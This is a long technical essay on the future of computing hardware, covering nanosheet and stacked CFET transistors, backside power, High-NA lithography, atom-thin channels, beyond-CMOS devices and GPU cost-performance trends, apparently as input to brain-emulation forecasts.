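Samsung sold the first chips with nanosheet transistors in 2022, for mining cryptocurrency, and followed with a phone processor in late 2025. Each transistor has four sheets in Intel's 18A process and three in TSMC's N2. The gain in density has been modest. Memory, for example, became up to 23% denser at Intel and 12% denser at TSMC, according to IEEE Spectrum (2025).

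The transistor works, but it is unclear how many more generations it can serve. Shorter gates need thinner sheets. Intel has made transistors with 6-nanometre gates and 3-nanometre-thick sheets in which electrons moved as freely as before, but Lammers reports that electrons scattered more off the surfaces of thinner sheets. The gates in today's chips do not need sheets that thin. Cell height is the tighter constraint, because the n-type and p-type transistors sit side by side with a gap between them. One remedy, imec's forksheet, puts an insulating wall in the gap so that the two can sit closer together. In 2023 imec expected it to shrink cells by 20%.

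### Power from the back of the chip

In most chips, power and signals share the wiring above the transistors. Current may pass through 15 or more layers of metal, losing voltage in each, and the power lines take up space that signals could use. With backside power delivery, manufacturers thin the wafer from below and run the power lines on its underside. Intel's version, PowerVia, brings the current up to the transistor's contacts. TSMC's version connects directly to the source and drain from underneath, which is harder to make but saves more space.

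Intel already uses PowerVia in 18A. TSMC scheduled mass production of A16, its first process with backside power, for the last quarter of 2026. VLSI Symposium's *Technical Highlights from the 2026 Symposium on VLSI Technology and Circuits* (2026) gives A16's gains over an improved version of N2 as 8% to 10% more speed or 15% to 20% less power, along with 8% to 10% more density. If TSMC charges $45,000 for an A16 wafer, the highest price reported, customers will pay 50% more than for N2 and get at most 10% more transistors, which would raise the cost per transistor by more than a third.

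Heat is the main technical risk of backside power. Transistors normally sit on thick silicon that spreads their heat, and backside power replaces most of that silicon with wiring. In 2022 imec argued that the copper in the wiring would carry away enough heat to limit the problem, though designers would still have to account for it. Intel's improved process, 18A-P, lowers thermal resistance, which suggests that heat removal in the earlier version needed improvement. With this and other changes, 18A-P runs 9% faster at the same power.

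Moving the power wires to the back of the chip increases density only once. From the A14 node on, imec also wants to move some of the signal wires there, after which little will be left on the front to move. Many chips can do without backside power for now, but imec considers it a requirement for the stacked transistors that come later.

### Printing finer lines

Lithography machines project light through a patterned mask, and the narrowest line they can print depends on the wavelength $\lambda$ and on the numerical aperture (NA), a measure of how wide a cone of light the optics can focus:

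$$\text{line width} = k_1 \frac{\lambda}{\text{NA}}$$

The factor $k_1$ depends on the process and can't go below 0.25 in a single exposure. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres, which air and glass absorb, so they work in a vacuum with mirrors in place of lenses. All of them come from the Dutch company ASML. A $k_1$ of about 0.32 reproduces the resolution that ASML quotes for its first two types, and puts the third at roughly 6 nanometres:

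| Machine | NA | Finest line (nm) | Finest wire pitch (nm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard EUV | 0.33 | 13 | 26 |
| High-NA | 0.55 | 8 | 16 |
| Hyper-NA | 0.75 | about 6 | about 12 |

Wires at N2 are 22 nanometres apart, which is too fine for one standard exposure. Manufacturers print such layers in two or more steps, and each extra step takes time and adds defects. A High-NA machine can print them in one exposure. For A3, imec gives a wire pitch of 12 to 16 nanometres, so High-NA would only just reach the upper end, and the lower end would need Hyper-NA or a return to multiple exposures.

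ASML shipped the first High-NA machine to Intel in December 2023, and a second-generation one passed Intel's acceptance tests two years later. In its 2026 roadmap, imec expected chipmakers to adopt the machines at the A14 node, which matched Intel's plans but not TSMC's. According to headlines in Bits&Chips, by September TSMC had embraced them too, ASML expected them to be ready for production by the end of the year, and Samsung planned to use them for DRAM in 2028.

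The optics are therefore further along than the rest of the process. That month imec reported single-exposure lines at a pitch of 22 nanometres, using improved versions of the usual light-sensitive coating, or resist. The pitch still has to shrink to 16 nanometres. An EUV photon carries about 14 times the energy of a photon of the older 193-nanometre light, so the same dose contains about a fourteenth as many photons. With so few photons, chance variations in where they land can roughen or break a line.

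High-NA optics also shrink the mask's pattern eightfold in one direction, instead of fourfold, which halves the area one exposure covers. The biggest processors fill most of the current area, so their makers would have to stitch two exposures together or split the design into smaller chips.

The first High-NA machine cost about $400 million, and these machines pay off only where they replace enough extra exposures. Hyper-NA has been on ASML's roadmap since 2024, but nobody has built a Hyper-NA machine.

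### Stacking the two halves of a switch

CMOS logic needs n-type and p-type transistors in pairs. A complementary field-effect transistor, or CFET, stacks one on top of the other. In principle this halves the area, but real cells shrink less because both transistors need contacts, and the lower transistor's contacts have to be routed past the upper one. Intel's experiments suggest that logic would shrink by 30% to 50%, according to Always Be Curious.

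Manufacturers can build a CFET in two ways. In a monolithic CFET, they grow all six or eight sheets as a single stack, then turn the lower ones into one type of transistor and the upper ones into the other. The steps for the upper transistor must not damage the lower one, which rules out many of the usual high-temperature treatments. In a sequential CFET, they finish the lower transistor first and then bond a second layer of silicon on top. This gives them a wider choice of materials, but the bond adds unwanted capacitance and has to be nearly perfect across the whole wafer.

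TSMC has made the most progress with the monolithic kind. It presented individual transistors in 2023, then an inverter, the simplest logic circuit. In December 2025, at the International Electron Devices Meeting (IEDM), it showed a ring oscillator with 101 stages and what EMSNow's *The 2025 IEEE International Electron Devices Meeting To Showcase Latest Technologies* (2025) calls the world's smallest six-transistor memory cell. A ring oscillator is a loop of an odd number of inverters. Each one flips the signal, so the loop keeps oscillating as long as every stage works, and its frequency shows how fast the transistors switch.

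In June 2026 Samsung presented stacked transistors at a gate pitch of 42 nanometres, with three sheets in each half. Intel showed inverters with backside power at a pitch of 45 nanometres, which worked at supply voltages from 0.3 to 1 volt. Imec wants a pitch of 42 nanometres from A10 to A5, so the laboratories have already reached the right size. But they have not yet put enough of these transistors in one circuit. TSMC's oscillator had about a thousand, and a large processor has tens of billions.

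IBM's prototype, also from June 2026, is a sequential CFET called the nanostack. IBM Research's *Introducing the first sub-1 nanometer node chip* announced a projected density of about 100 billion transistors on a chip the size of a fingernail, twice that of IBM's 2021 prototype. The experiments covered the bonding, the use of different channels for the two types of transistor, and a working inverter, according to IBM's press release, carried by I-Connect007 (2026).

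The design has two unusual features. First, IBM uses silicon cut at different angles to the crystal for the two types of transistor, because electrons, which carry the current in n-type transistors, and holes, which carry it in p-type ones, move best through different cuts. IBM builds the p-type transistors in silicon cut for holes, bonds a thin layer cut for electrons on top, and makes the n-type transistors in that layer. The two sets of transistors line up well because IBM prints the upper layer after bonding. Second, IBM offsets the upper transistors from the lower ones, like bricks in a wall, so that wires can reach both directly.

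This reduces gate pitch times cell height from 6,045 square nanometres in IBM's 2 nm technology to 2,958, according to More Than Moore's figures. The same approach without the offset gives 3,953. The 2,958 figure falls between the A7 and A5 nodes on imec's roadmap.

IBM seems to have dealt with the heat damage. Making the upper transistors with a conventional process raised the threshold voltage from 0.35 to 0.55 volts and increased gate leakage about 100-fold, but with IBM's method both stayed close to normal. The transistors needed a gate voltage change of 68 to 70 millivolts to cut the current tenfold, compared with the theoretical minimum of 60.

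Memory may benefit even more than logic. IBM's smallest memory cell would measure 0.011 square micrometres, about half the size of TSMC's cells, which have not shrunk since the 5 nm generation. More Than Moore estimates a practical density of 55 to 59 megabits per square millimetre, compared with 38 today.

IBM's density claims need some discounting, though. Its 2021 announcement implied 333 million transistors per square millimetre, but five years later TSMC's N2 has about 236 million. For the nanostack, IBM's transistor count for a fingernail-sized chip implies 667 million per square millimetre, while More Than Moore calculates 382 to 548 million from the structure's dimensions, using a standard mix of cells.

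Heat during operation is a separate worry. IBM promises chips that are 70% more efficient, so each operation would take about 59% of the energy. But the same circuits would fit in 49% of the area, so at the same speed the chip would give off 20% more heat per unit area. Engineers would also need new design software that can model heat and mechanical stress inside a cell, and new ways to inspect transistors buried under other transistors.

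IBM expects the nanostack to take at least five years to reach volume production, which would require a manufacturing partner. In November 2026, according to 凤凰网's *跟韬定律一个方向！芯片上下堆叠，商用要等到2036年* (2026), a Chinese news report, imec's chief executive Patrick Vandenameele put commercial CFETs in 2036, at the A5 node. Six months earlier, imec had named A7, in 2033, as the likely starting point. Its 2022 roadmap had placed them around 2032, so the projected wait is still about ten years.

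The later date is more plausible. SemiWiki quotes an IBM fellow's rule that an idea takes ten years to go from an IEDM paper to volume production, so TSMC's oscillator would lead to a product around 2035. The nanosheet roughly fits this rule, since IBM unveiled it in 2015, Samsung sold a niche chip in 2022, and large-scale products came in late 2025. No manufacturer has announced a date for CFETs.

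Companies also have a reason to delay CFETs, because a new structure requires huge investments in tools. All About Industries' *Scaling Monolithic CFETs Across Multiple Logic Technology Nodes* explains that the structure has to last for several nodes to be worth the risk. For A7, imec (2024) proposed a cell with two rows of CFETs sharing a vertical connection, partly to show that the structure would last. If CFETs are delayed until A5, ordinary nanosheets will have to reach A7's 80-nanometre cell height on their own. That would be their fourth generation, and imec's Julien Ryckaert already sees "more and more challenges" there.

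### Several layers of logic

A CFET stacks two transistors within a cell. Manufacturers can also stack whole layers of circuits, each with its own wiring. Imec's CMOS 2.0 proposal is to divide a processor into such layers and make each with the process that suits it. Only the densest logic would need the newest and most expensive process, while cache memory and the circuits for input, output and power could use older ones.

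The layers need many connections between them. In May 2026, imec and EV Group, which makes bonding machines, presented two wafers joined with connections 200 nanometres apart, or 25 million per square millimetre (EV Group, 2026). That is one connection for every ten gate pitches of logic at A10. This spacing is fine enough to split a processor between layers, but far too coarse to split individual cells.

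Another route is to build the upper layers directly on the lower ones. Penn Engineering's *Scientists and U.S. Foundry Achieve 3D Chip Breakthrough to Accelerate AI* (December 2025) announced a multilayer chip of this general kind, which four American universities made with SkyWater, a commercial manufacturer. The method therefore no longer depends on a university laboratory.

Huawei already sells stacked logic in a phone processor, the Kirin 9050 Pro. The Chinese report credits it with 238 million transistors per square millimetre, 53.5% more than before, thanks to what Huawei calls logic folding. More Than Moore rejects that way of counting because, by the same reasoning, bonding five chips together would give five times the density. Stacking does add components per chip, which is what Moore counted, but it doesn't increase the number of transistors per unit of processed silicon, which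 is closer to what a buyer pays for.

Defects further raise the cost of stacked chips. If 80% of the chips on each of two wafers work, and the manufacturer can't sort them before bonding, only 64% of the bonded pairs will work. Heat from the lower layer also has to pass through the upper one or through the wiring below.

The case for stacking is stronger for memory, which runs cooler. On imec's roadmap, memory moves into the interposer, the slab of silicon that connects the chips in a package. Its density rises from about 40 megabits per square millimetre at N2 to 300 at A2, doubling every 5.2 years. At A2, each square centimetre would hold 3.75 gigabytes next to the processor. (Always Be Curious gives 37 megabytes, but that is the figure for a square millimetre.) This could help a program that has to keep fetching data, such as a brain emulation, more than the denser logic would.

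### Channels a few atoms thick

Silicon channels leak current when gates are much shorter than 10 nanometres. Making the channels thin enough to stop the leakage also makes them slower. The proposed replacements are compounds such as molybdenum disulphide and tungsten diselenide, which naturally form sheets with a layer of metal atoms between two layers of sulphur or selenium. A single sheet is less than a nanometre thick, has a smooth surface and still conducts reasonably well. Electrons also tunnel through these materials less easily than through silicon.

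Researchers had made good individual transistors this way for years, but usually with large contacts or older printing methods. In June 2026 imec, ASML and TSMC presented both n-type and p-type transistors with a gate pitch of 50 nanometres, made on the 300-millimetre wafers that chip factories use. Semiconductor Today (2026) reports that 94% of the transistors worked, defined as having a highest current more than 100,000 times their lowest. Both types switched off at zero gate voltage, and the p-type transistors came close to the best laboratory devices.

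The team reversed the usual order. They etched trenches and filled them with tungsten to serve as contacts, then laid the atom-thin sheet on top and put the gate over it. The fragile sheet therefore avoided much of the processing. A single EUV exposure per layer kept the dimensions small.

A 94% yield is impressive for a new material, but only about one in 500 circuits of 100 such transistors would work. For a block of a billion transistors without spares to have an even chance of working, the failure rate would have to be below one in a billion.

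The channels were also at least 28 nanometres long, a length at which silicon works well. The result shows that a factory could handle the material, but not yet that the material beats silicon at the sizes where silicon fails.

The June result settles only some of the problems that Wong and colleagues listed in January 2026. Growing good sheets can take more than 800 °C, too hot for a partly finished chip, so researchers grow them elsewhere and transfer them. The June team moved theirs in pieces the size of a chip or a small wafer, which would be hard at factory scale. Transfer also tears and contaminates the sheets, and an accidental second layer changes their electrical properties. Contact resistance has to stay below 100 ohm-micrometres at the low voltages that chips use, but many of the best results so far needed higher voltages. In TSMC's 2025 study, atom-thin transistors still took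 more than 100 millivolts to cut the current tenfold, so they would either leak more than silicon or need a higher voltage.

Manufacturers also can't tune the material as they tune silicon, by firing atoms of other elements into it, because that would wreck a sheet three atoms thick. For now, researchers change the metals and insulators around the sheet instead.

By the ten-year rule, the June 2026 transistors could reach products around 2036. On imec's roadmap, these transistors come later, as channels for the last generation of CFETs, and A2 is now due around 2041. The June 2026 transistors would therefore depend on CFETs reaching production first.

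## Devices that might replace the silicon transistor

Every transistor on imec's roadmap, including those with atom-thin channels, is a CMOS transistor, in which a gate voltage raises or lowers a barrier to the flow of charge. Physicists have proposed many beyond-CMOS devices, which switch using magnetism, superconductivity or moving parts instead. Several would use far less energy than silicon transistors if they worked as hoped, but a replacement would also have to meet many other requirements.

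### What a replacement has to do

*Beyond CMOS* (2023), the IRDS chapter on these devices, lists nine properties that designers want from a logic switch. Many of them matter because logic gates feed one another in long chains. A gate's output must be strong enough to drive several more gates, which takes amplification, and must not disturb the gate's own inputs. Each gate also has to restore the signal. If every gate passed on only 95% of the difference between a 0 and a 1, less than 8% would remain after 50 gates. Silicon gates avoid this loss because each one connects its output to the supply voltage or to ground.

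Designers must also be able to build every logical function out of a replacement device, including the inverter. The spin torque majority gate, a magnetic device, still lacked an efficient inverter in 2023.

A replacement device must also be durable. A transistor that switches 100 million times a second for five years switches about $1.6 \times 10^{16}$ times. Tiny mechanical relays, which make and break a metal contact, leak no current when open and can work at well under a volt. In tests at 2.5 volts, relays with tungsten contacts lasted up to a billion cycles, which that transistor would complete in ten seconds. IRDS cites a projection of more than $10^{16}$ cycles at lower voltages.

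Silicon transistors also keep improving while researchers work on alternatives. According to IRDS, even a special-purpose processor made from new devices would probably have to perform about ten times better than its silicon equivalent to be worth building.

### How the IRDS rates the candidates

Researchers have not yet built many of these devices, so comparisons with silicon rely mostly on simulation. The Nanoelectronics Research Initiative, a programme backed by US chipmakers, modelled a simplified 32-bit arithmetic unit made from each device and compared its energy use and delay with those of a projected 5 nm silicon version.

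Tunnelling devices did slightly better than silicon on energy multiplied by delay. Most of the others were worse on energy, delay or both, and the magnetic ones tended to be slower without saving any energy. IRDS concluded that nobody had identified a device competitive with the silicon transistor, and that none of the current candidates was likely to replace it entirely. It considered it more promising to use some of them alongside silicon for tasks that suit them.

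That assessment dates from 2023, and IRDS has since published a 2024 edition and a 2025 update. If anything, the benchmark overstates how well the new devices compare with silicon, because it assumes they will work as designed and compares them with 5 nm silicon, which is now two generations old.

In 2014, experts at a roadmap workshop voted on 14 logic devices. Carbon nanotube, tunnelling and nanowire transistors were among those they considered most promising. The nanowire transistor, which has a gate surrounding a thin silicon channel, differed least from the technology of the time and is closely related to the nanosheet transistors now on sale.

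### Transistors that switch off more sharply

An ordinary transistor needs at least 60 millivolts of gate voltage for each tenfold cut in current, a figure called the subthreshold swing. A transistor with a swing of 30 millivolts would need half the voltage for the same ratio of on to off current, and so would use a quarter of the energy.

In a tunnelling transistor, electrons pass through an energy barrier instead of going over it. The gate shifts the energy levels in the channel until filled levels on one side line up with empty ones on the other, and then current starts abruptly. The source material has a gap in its energy levels where electrons with unusually high thermal energy would otherwise be, so they don't make the switching more gradual.

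Simulations typically give swings of 20 to 30 millivolts. The lowest measured swing that IRDS lists is about 20 millivolts, but at a current of only 0.1 picoamperes per micrometre of transistor width. Even a low-power chip needs at least 1 microampere per micrometre, ten million times as much. A nanowire device made of indium arsenide and related materials had a swing of 48 millivolts at a much higher current, 0.067 microamperes per micrometre. Its swing stayed under 60 millivolts up to 0.31 microamperes, about a third of the minimum useful current.

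Defects are the main obstacle because each one can give electrons another path through the barrier. Optical measurements of pure gallium arsenide suggest that its energy levels cut off sharply enough for a swing of 17 millivolts, but electrical measurements on real diodes have generally implied more than 90 millivolts. *The Evolution of Semiconductor Devices* (Subramanian, 2026) still classes tunnelling transistors as beyond-CMOS technology.

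A negative-capacitance transistor keeps the ordinary channel and amplifies the gate voltage instead. It replaces the insulator under the gate with a ferroelectric, a material with a built-in electric polarisation that a voltage can reverse. Under the right conditions, the voltage across this layer falls as charge builds up, so the layer acts like a capacitor with a negative value. If $C_f$ is its capacitance and $C_s$ that of the transistor underneath, the channel receives the gate voltage multiplied by

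$$\frac{|C_f|}{|C_f| - C_s}$$

When $|C_f|$ is three times $C_s$, the gain is 1.5 and the swing falls from 60 to 40 millivolts. If $C_s$ is larger than $|C_f|$, the device becomes unstable and behaves like a memory.

The ferroelectric can be a modified form of the hafnium oxide that chipmakers already use. GlobalFoundries, a contract chipmaker, put the modified oxide into 14 nm FinFETs and reported a better swing, less leakage and circuits running at gigahertz speeds. Other researchers have reported swings below 60 millivolts in FinFETs with 30-nanometre gates.

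However, IRDS notes in its discussion of a different device that the amplification should be negligible in a well-designed transistor below its threshold. In that state the channel's voltage follows the gate's, so $C_s$ in the formula is close to zero and the gain is close to one. The ferroelectric may therefore be most useful for improving transistors whose gates control the channel poorly, rather than for overcoming the limit.

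IRDS added the topological transistor to its roadmap in the 2023 cycle (Haworth, *Topological transistors added to IEEE International Roadmap*, 2024). The transistor's channel is a thin material that insulates in the middle but conducts along its edges with very little scattering. An electric field can turn the material into an ordinary insulator, which stops the edges from conducting. In simulations, a version with added ferroelectric layers used a tenth of the voltage and an eighth of the energy of a gate-all-around silicon transistor. Experimenters have switched one such material with an electric field, but nobody had built the proposed transistor by 2023.

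### Carbon nanotubes

Carbon nanotubes are cylinders of carbon atoms about a nanometre across. At room temperature, electrons can pass through a short nanotube with almost no scattering, so a nanotube transistor could be very small and fast at low voltage. Researchers have made nanotube transistors with channels 9 nanometres long that avoid the leakage seen in silicon transistors of that length.

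In December 2024 a team led by Peking University presented transistors with about 400 parallel nanotubes per micrometre of width, more than three times the minimum density listed as necessary in the IRDS. According to Semiconductor Digest, their current responded more strongly to gate voltage than that of any conventional flat silicon transistor. But their gates were 100 nanometres long, while Intel showed silicon transistors with 6-nanometre gates at the same conference, so the result doesn't show that nanotubes would outperform silicon at the sizes where silicon performs poorly.

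Purity is a harder problem, because some tubes conduct like metal and can't switch off, depending on how the carbon sheet is rolled. IRDS sets a target of 99.9999% semiconducting tubes. At the minimum tube density it specifies, a transistor 40 nanometres wide would contain five tubes, so a chip with 10 billion transistors that met the purity target would still contain about 50,000 metallic tubes. Manufacturers would need even purer material, a way to destroy the metallic tubes, or circuits that tolerate them. IRDS still reports steady progress and no fundamental obstacle, a better assessment than it gives most of the other devices.

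### Magnetic logic

Magnetic devices keep their state without power, so they use no energy while idle. In domain wall logic, a thin magnetic wire contains two regions magnetised in opposite directions, and a current pushes the boundary between them along the wire. A sensor on top has a high or low resistance depending on which region lies beneath it, and this resistance controls the current to the next device. Designers can set the threshold so that the boundary moves only if both inputs supply current. A single device then performs the same function as a four-transistor silicon gate in a twentieth of the area.

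IRDS gives a predicted energy of $5 \times 10^{-18}$ joules per switch, about 60 times less than Ho and colleagues' estimate for a silicon transistor. But scaling down from the currents measured in prototypes gives $7.5 \times 10^{-15}$ joules, or 25 times more than silicon. Speed is even worse, with a simulated 32-bit adder taking 495 nanoseconds, or almost 1,500 clock cycles of a 3 GHz processor.

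The devices also vary too much from one operation to the next. In 2021, prototypes showed variation of 7% to 10%, and a model using the upper figure predicted that a one-bit adder would be correct 90% of the time. If 32 of these adders were chained and failed independently, their sum would be correct about 3% of the time. Cutting the variation below 5% should bring a one-bit adder's accuracy close to 100%.

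Magnetoelectric transistors may avoid the slow speed and high currents of magnetic devices switched by current, because a voltage switches their magnetic layer directly. A one-bit adder is projected to need under 20 picoseconds and $2 \times 10^{-17}$ joules. By 2023, researchers could switch the magnetic material by voltage alone, but IRDS described the transistor itself as only almost "in hand".

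Magnetic devices have already succeeded in memory, where keeping data without power matters more than switching quickly. TSMC, Samsung and GlobalFoundries all offer magnetic memory built into other chips.

### Superconducting logic

A superconductor carries current without resistance, and a closed superconducting loop can hold magnetic flux only in whole multiples of a tiny unit, the flux quantum. Superconducting logic represents bits by these quanta or by the direction of a current, and switches them with Josephson junctions, which are thin gaps between two superconductors. An 8-bit adder built with a low-energy type of this logic used 24 times the thermal energy $k_BT$ per junction. At its working temperature of 4.2 kelvin, that is about $1.4 \times 10^{-21}$ joules, or 200,000 times less than a silicon switch uses.

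Cooling takes back much of the gain. Even a perfect refrigerator needs

$$\frac{300 - 4.2}{4.2} \approx 70$$

joules to remove one joule of heat at 4.2 kelvin, and real ones need several times more. If the figure were 1,000, the junction would still come out 200 times ahead.

Size is a bigger problem. A loop can hold one flux quantum only if its inductance times its current is about $2 \times 10^{-15}$ webers. At a typical current of 0.1 milliamperes, this takes a wire tens of micrometres long, hundreds of times the gate pitch of a silicon transistor, which makes dense memory hard to build. IRDS cites one demonstration that used a reversible version of this logic and stored eight bits. Without a matching memory, low-energy logic would not help a brain emulation much.

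### Reversible computing

Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information, and ordinary logic erases some at almost every step. Three of the four possible inputs to an AND gate give the output 0, so the output isn't enough to recover the inputs. A reversible circuit keeps enough extra outputs to run backwards. Charles Bennett of IBM showed in 1973 that any computation can be done reversibly, though this takes extra steps or memory.

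To save energy in practice, the circuit also has to move its charge gently. An ordinary gate connects a wire straight to the supply voltage, and $\frac{1}{2}CV^2$ turns into heat in the resistance $R$ along the way. If the supply voltage instead rises gradually over a time $t$, the loss falls to

$$\frac{1}{2}CV^2 \times \frac{2RC}{t}$$

A rise lasting 100 times $RC$ therefore wastes only a fiftieth as much. The circuit later returns the charge to the supply.

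Slow circuits can still be worthwhile when heat is what limits a computer. Suppose $N$ circuits each take a time $t$ per operation and lose an energy $c/t$. Together they perform $N/t$ operations a second and use a power of $P = Nc/t^2$. Eliminating $t$ gives a total speed of

$$\sqrt{\frac{NP}{c}}$$

so four times as many circuits do twice the work with the same power. But they also need four times as much silicon, which doubles the hardware cost of each operation. Reversible computing would therefore make computing cheaper only if energy were the main expense or the circuits themselves became very cheap.

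In simulations of advanced CMOS, this kind of switching used 10 to 100 times less energy per cycle at 1 to 5 GHz. The main obstacle is the power supply, which has to recover the energy and reuse it. If it recovers 90%, the total saving can't exceed tenfold, however little energy the logic itself loses. IRDS calls for oscillators with extremely low losses, and the logic must not disturb their oscillation.

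Superconducting circuits come closest to the ideal. Researchers have operated reversible adders of one and eight bits. Calculations put the one-bit adder's energy loss below $k_BT$ at frequencies under 20 MHz, and the loss keeps falling as the circuit slows down, whereas the ordinary version's loss stops falling below 1 GHz. These figures exclude losses in the power supply, so they show that the principle works but not that a whole computer would save energy.

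### Why quantum computers don't help in general

A quantum computer can hold a combination of a vast number of states, but measuring it gives only one of them. It is faster than a conventional computer when an algorithm can make the wrong answers cancel out, as in factoring large numbers or simulating molecules.

Running a brain emulation is different because the computer has to use the state of every neuron at one moment to calculate the next, and nobody knows a general quantum shortcut for such step-by-step work. Mathematicians have proved that for some simple tasks there is hardly any quantum shortcut. For example, to find out whether a list of bits contains an odd number of ones, a quantum computer needs at least half as many lookups as there are bits in the list.

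Quantum computers would also have to take in and output the data about synapses as classical bits. They might still help simulate particular molecules, if an emulation had to include chemistry at that level.

### The successors proposed in 2008

In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom listed technologies that might take over from semiconductors, while calling the question "conjectural". Fifteen years later, IRDS's review covered most of them:

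| Candidate | Position in 2008 | Position in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Y-branch switches, which steer electrons into one of two paths | Proposed for reversible gates | Not among the logic devices reviewed |
| Superconducting logic | Simple microprocessors | Fast microprocessors and small reversible circuits |
| Optical computing | Gates approaching the performance of electronic ones | Mainly a proposal for multiplying matrices in AI chips |
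| Quantum-dot automata, which pass signals between trapped electrons without a current | Laboratory devices | Simulated processors, but no practical way to make them |
| Spintronics (magnetic logic) | Little heat, but perhaps too slow | Memory on sale; logic circuits of two or three devices |
| Molecular electronics | Simple nanotube circuits | Much better nanotube transistors; molecular memory dropped from the review |
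| Rod logic, which computes with sliding molecular rods | A design on paper | A more advanced design on paper |

Some obstacles have hardly changed. Sandberg and Bostrom noted that light takes more power than electronics over short distances, because a weak beam contains too few photons to give a steady signal. IRDS reports a similar difficulty and forecasts that optical arrays will beat analogue electronics only over distances above about 100 micrometres.

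The successor to rod logic has rotating joints made of single atomic bonds. In theory, it would use about $4 \times 10^{-26}$ joules per operation at 100 MHz, roughly 1/70,000 of Landauer's limit, but no existing technology can build it.

The list gave no dates and didn't predict which device would replace the silicon transistor, so it can't be wrong in the way a forecast can. But 18 years later, ordinary processors still use silicon transistors for their logic. They have kept improving through changes to the transistor's design, such as the FinFET and the gate-all-around transistor.

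### Whether history promises a successor

Sandberg and Bostrom argued that the need for a new technology was no strong reason to expect the trend to break. Computing had already moved from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits, and its memory from flip-flops to magnetic cores to semiconductors. They reproduced data from the economist William Nordhaus showing that computing per dollar grew exponentially from about 1940, through these changes.

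In the same data, computing per dollar was almost flat from the 1800s until 1940, while calculating machines had no electronics. Demand for calculation did not produce a better switch on schedule in that period, so a replacement for the silicon transistor may also be late.

Earlier replacements were also more developed by the time they were needed. Transistors were smaller than vacuum tubes and used less power, and companies were selling them in the 1950s while most computers still ran on tubes. Today's candidates haven't reached that stage. The last change in the basic type of logic, to CMOS, was largely complete by the end of the 1980s, so the precedents all come from a much smaller industry that had invested less in its existing methods.

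Sandberg and Bostrom expected large vested interests to pay for closing any technology gap, but those interests can also keep a successor out. In 2015, Intel and Micron announced 3D XPoint, a memory they said had a thousandth of flash's latency and a thousand times its endurance. It worked and went on sale, but flash kept getting cheaper, and Intel began winding the business down in 2022. The IRDS says there is little reason to risk replacing flash while it keeps improving.

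Sandberg and Bostrom thought growth was more likely to end for economic reasons, such as weaker demand, more expensive factories or longer development times. This forecast has done better than the list of successor devices. Factories have become much more expensive and new chip generations take longer to develop, although demand for computing has grown.

By the IBM fellow's ten-year rule, a device ready for the December 2026 conference would reach the market around 2036. Most of these candidates first have to work in circuits of more than a few devices, so they are unlikely to make computing cheaper before the 2040s.

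## Gains in computing that do not need smaller transistors

The hardware argument for brain emulation can hold without a successor to silicon, because it requires only that computing get cheaper. Since clock speeds stopped rising, much of the improvement has come from specialised chips, less precise arithmetic, extra processors, better software and larger budgets.

Some of these gains can recur and others happen only once, which makes a large difference to a forecast. A recurring gain shortens the decade time $D$. A one-off gain by a factor of $G$ leaves $D$ alone and brings the date forward by

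$$D \log_{10} G$$

years. Forecasters go wrong when they fit a line to a period full of one-off gains and project it as though there will always be another.

### What a dollar buys

The longest consistent record covers the GPUs that Nvidia sells for data centres. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, collected 102 models released between 2007 and 2025 and fitted a separate trend for each precision, the number of bits a chip uses to store a number. Peak speed doubled every 1.43 years for 16-bit numbers and every 1.67 years for 32-bit ones. Prices rose by almost 15% a year, so the amount of computing per dollar grew more slowly:

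| What a dollar buys | Growth per year | Doubling time (years) | Decade time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second | 40.8% | 2.0 | 6.7 |
| 32-bit operations per second | 31.3% | 2.5 | 8.5 |
| 64-bit operations per second, on GPUs with few 64-bit circuits | 4.9% | 14.4 | 48 |
| Memory capacity | 9.0% | 8.0 | 27 |
| Memory bandwidth (data moved per second) | 7.8% | 9.2 | 31 |

These launch prices are not adjusted for inflation, so the real gains were somewhat faster. The researchers found no reliable price for about a third of the GPUs.

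The 32-bit figure agrees with two other estimates they cite. The research group Epoch AI found growth of 30% a year, and the economist Martin Baily and his co-authors found that the cost of a given speed fell by about 24% a year, which is equivalent to 32% growth in speed per dollar. The three studies cover different mixes of chips, so the agreement may be partly luck, but a doubling time of 2.5 years is a reasonable central estimate.

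Epoch AI weighted AI chips by sales and found that performance per dollar, adjusted for inflation, grew 49% a year from 2023 to 2025. At that rate it doubles every 1.7 years, with a 90% interval of 1.4 to 2.3 years. Epoch AI measures performance as speed multiplied by the number of bits in each number, so a chip does not score higher for doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long.

Three years is a short record, and growth was uneven. Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. But it also doubled every 1.7 years over the nine years from Nvidia's P100 in 2016 to its GB300, which delivers 37 times as much performance per dollar.

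Part of a chip's price is the seller's profit. According to Epoch AI's figures, Google's TPU v6e delivers 2.5 times as much computing per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, but the TPU's cost is based on what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while the GB300's price includes Nvidia's profit margin. Competition could lower prices by some of that difference, but this would be a one-time gain.

### A thousandfold gain taken apart

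Nvidia has advertised a much faster trend, known as Huang's law after its chief executive. In 2024 it reported a thousandfold gain in eight years, which is a doubling every 0.8 years. As Del Sozzo and colleagues point out, that compares 19 trillion 16-bit operations per second on the P100 with 20,000 trillion 4-bit operations on the B200. Their figures and the shrinkage of WikiChip Fuse's imaginary chip from 16 nm to 5 nm allow a rough breakdown:

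| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| 4-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones | 4 |
| Skipping zeros | 2 |
| Circuits that multiply whole matrices | 5 |
| Two chips in one package | 2 |
| Smaller transistors | 4.6 |
| Everything else, such as larger chips and faster clocks | 2.9 |

Halving the number of bits used for each number usually doubles the speed, since each number needs less circuitry and memory. Going from 32 bits to 4 takes three halvings and gives a factor of eight. With a decade time of 8.5 years, that would bring a forecast forward by almost eight years. But a 4-bit number can take only 16 values, and only two more halvings are possible before reaching a single bit.

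Skipping zeros works when at least two numbers in every group of four are zero. It doubles peak speed for AI models that engineers have trimmed to fit this pattern.

The matrix circuits, which Nvidia calls tensor cores, make chips faster through specialisation. The first ones, in 2017, multiplied two 4-by-4 grids of numbers in one clock cycle, which takes 64 multiplications and additions. The chip therefore fetches fewer instructions for the same amount of arithmetic. Tensor cores gave Nvidia a fivefold lead over AMD in 16-bit arithmetic that year. AMD added similar circuits in 2020 and was 12% ahead by 2025. Designers can still enlarge these circuits, but they can't repeat the gain from first adding them.

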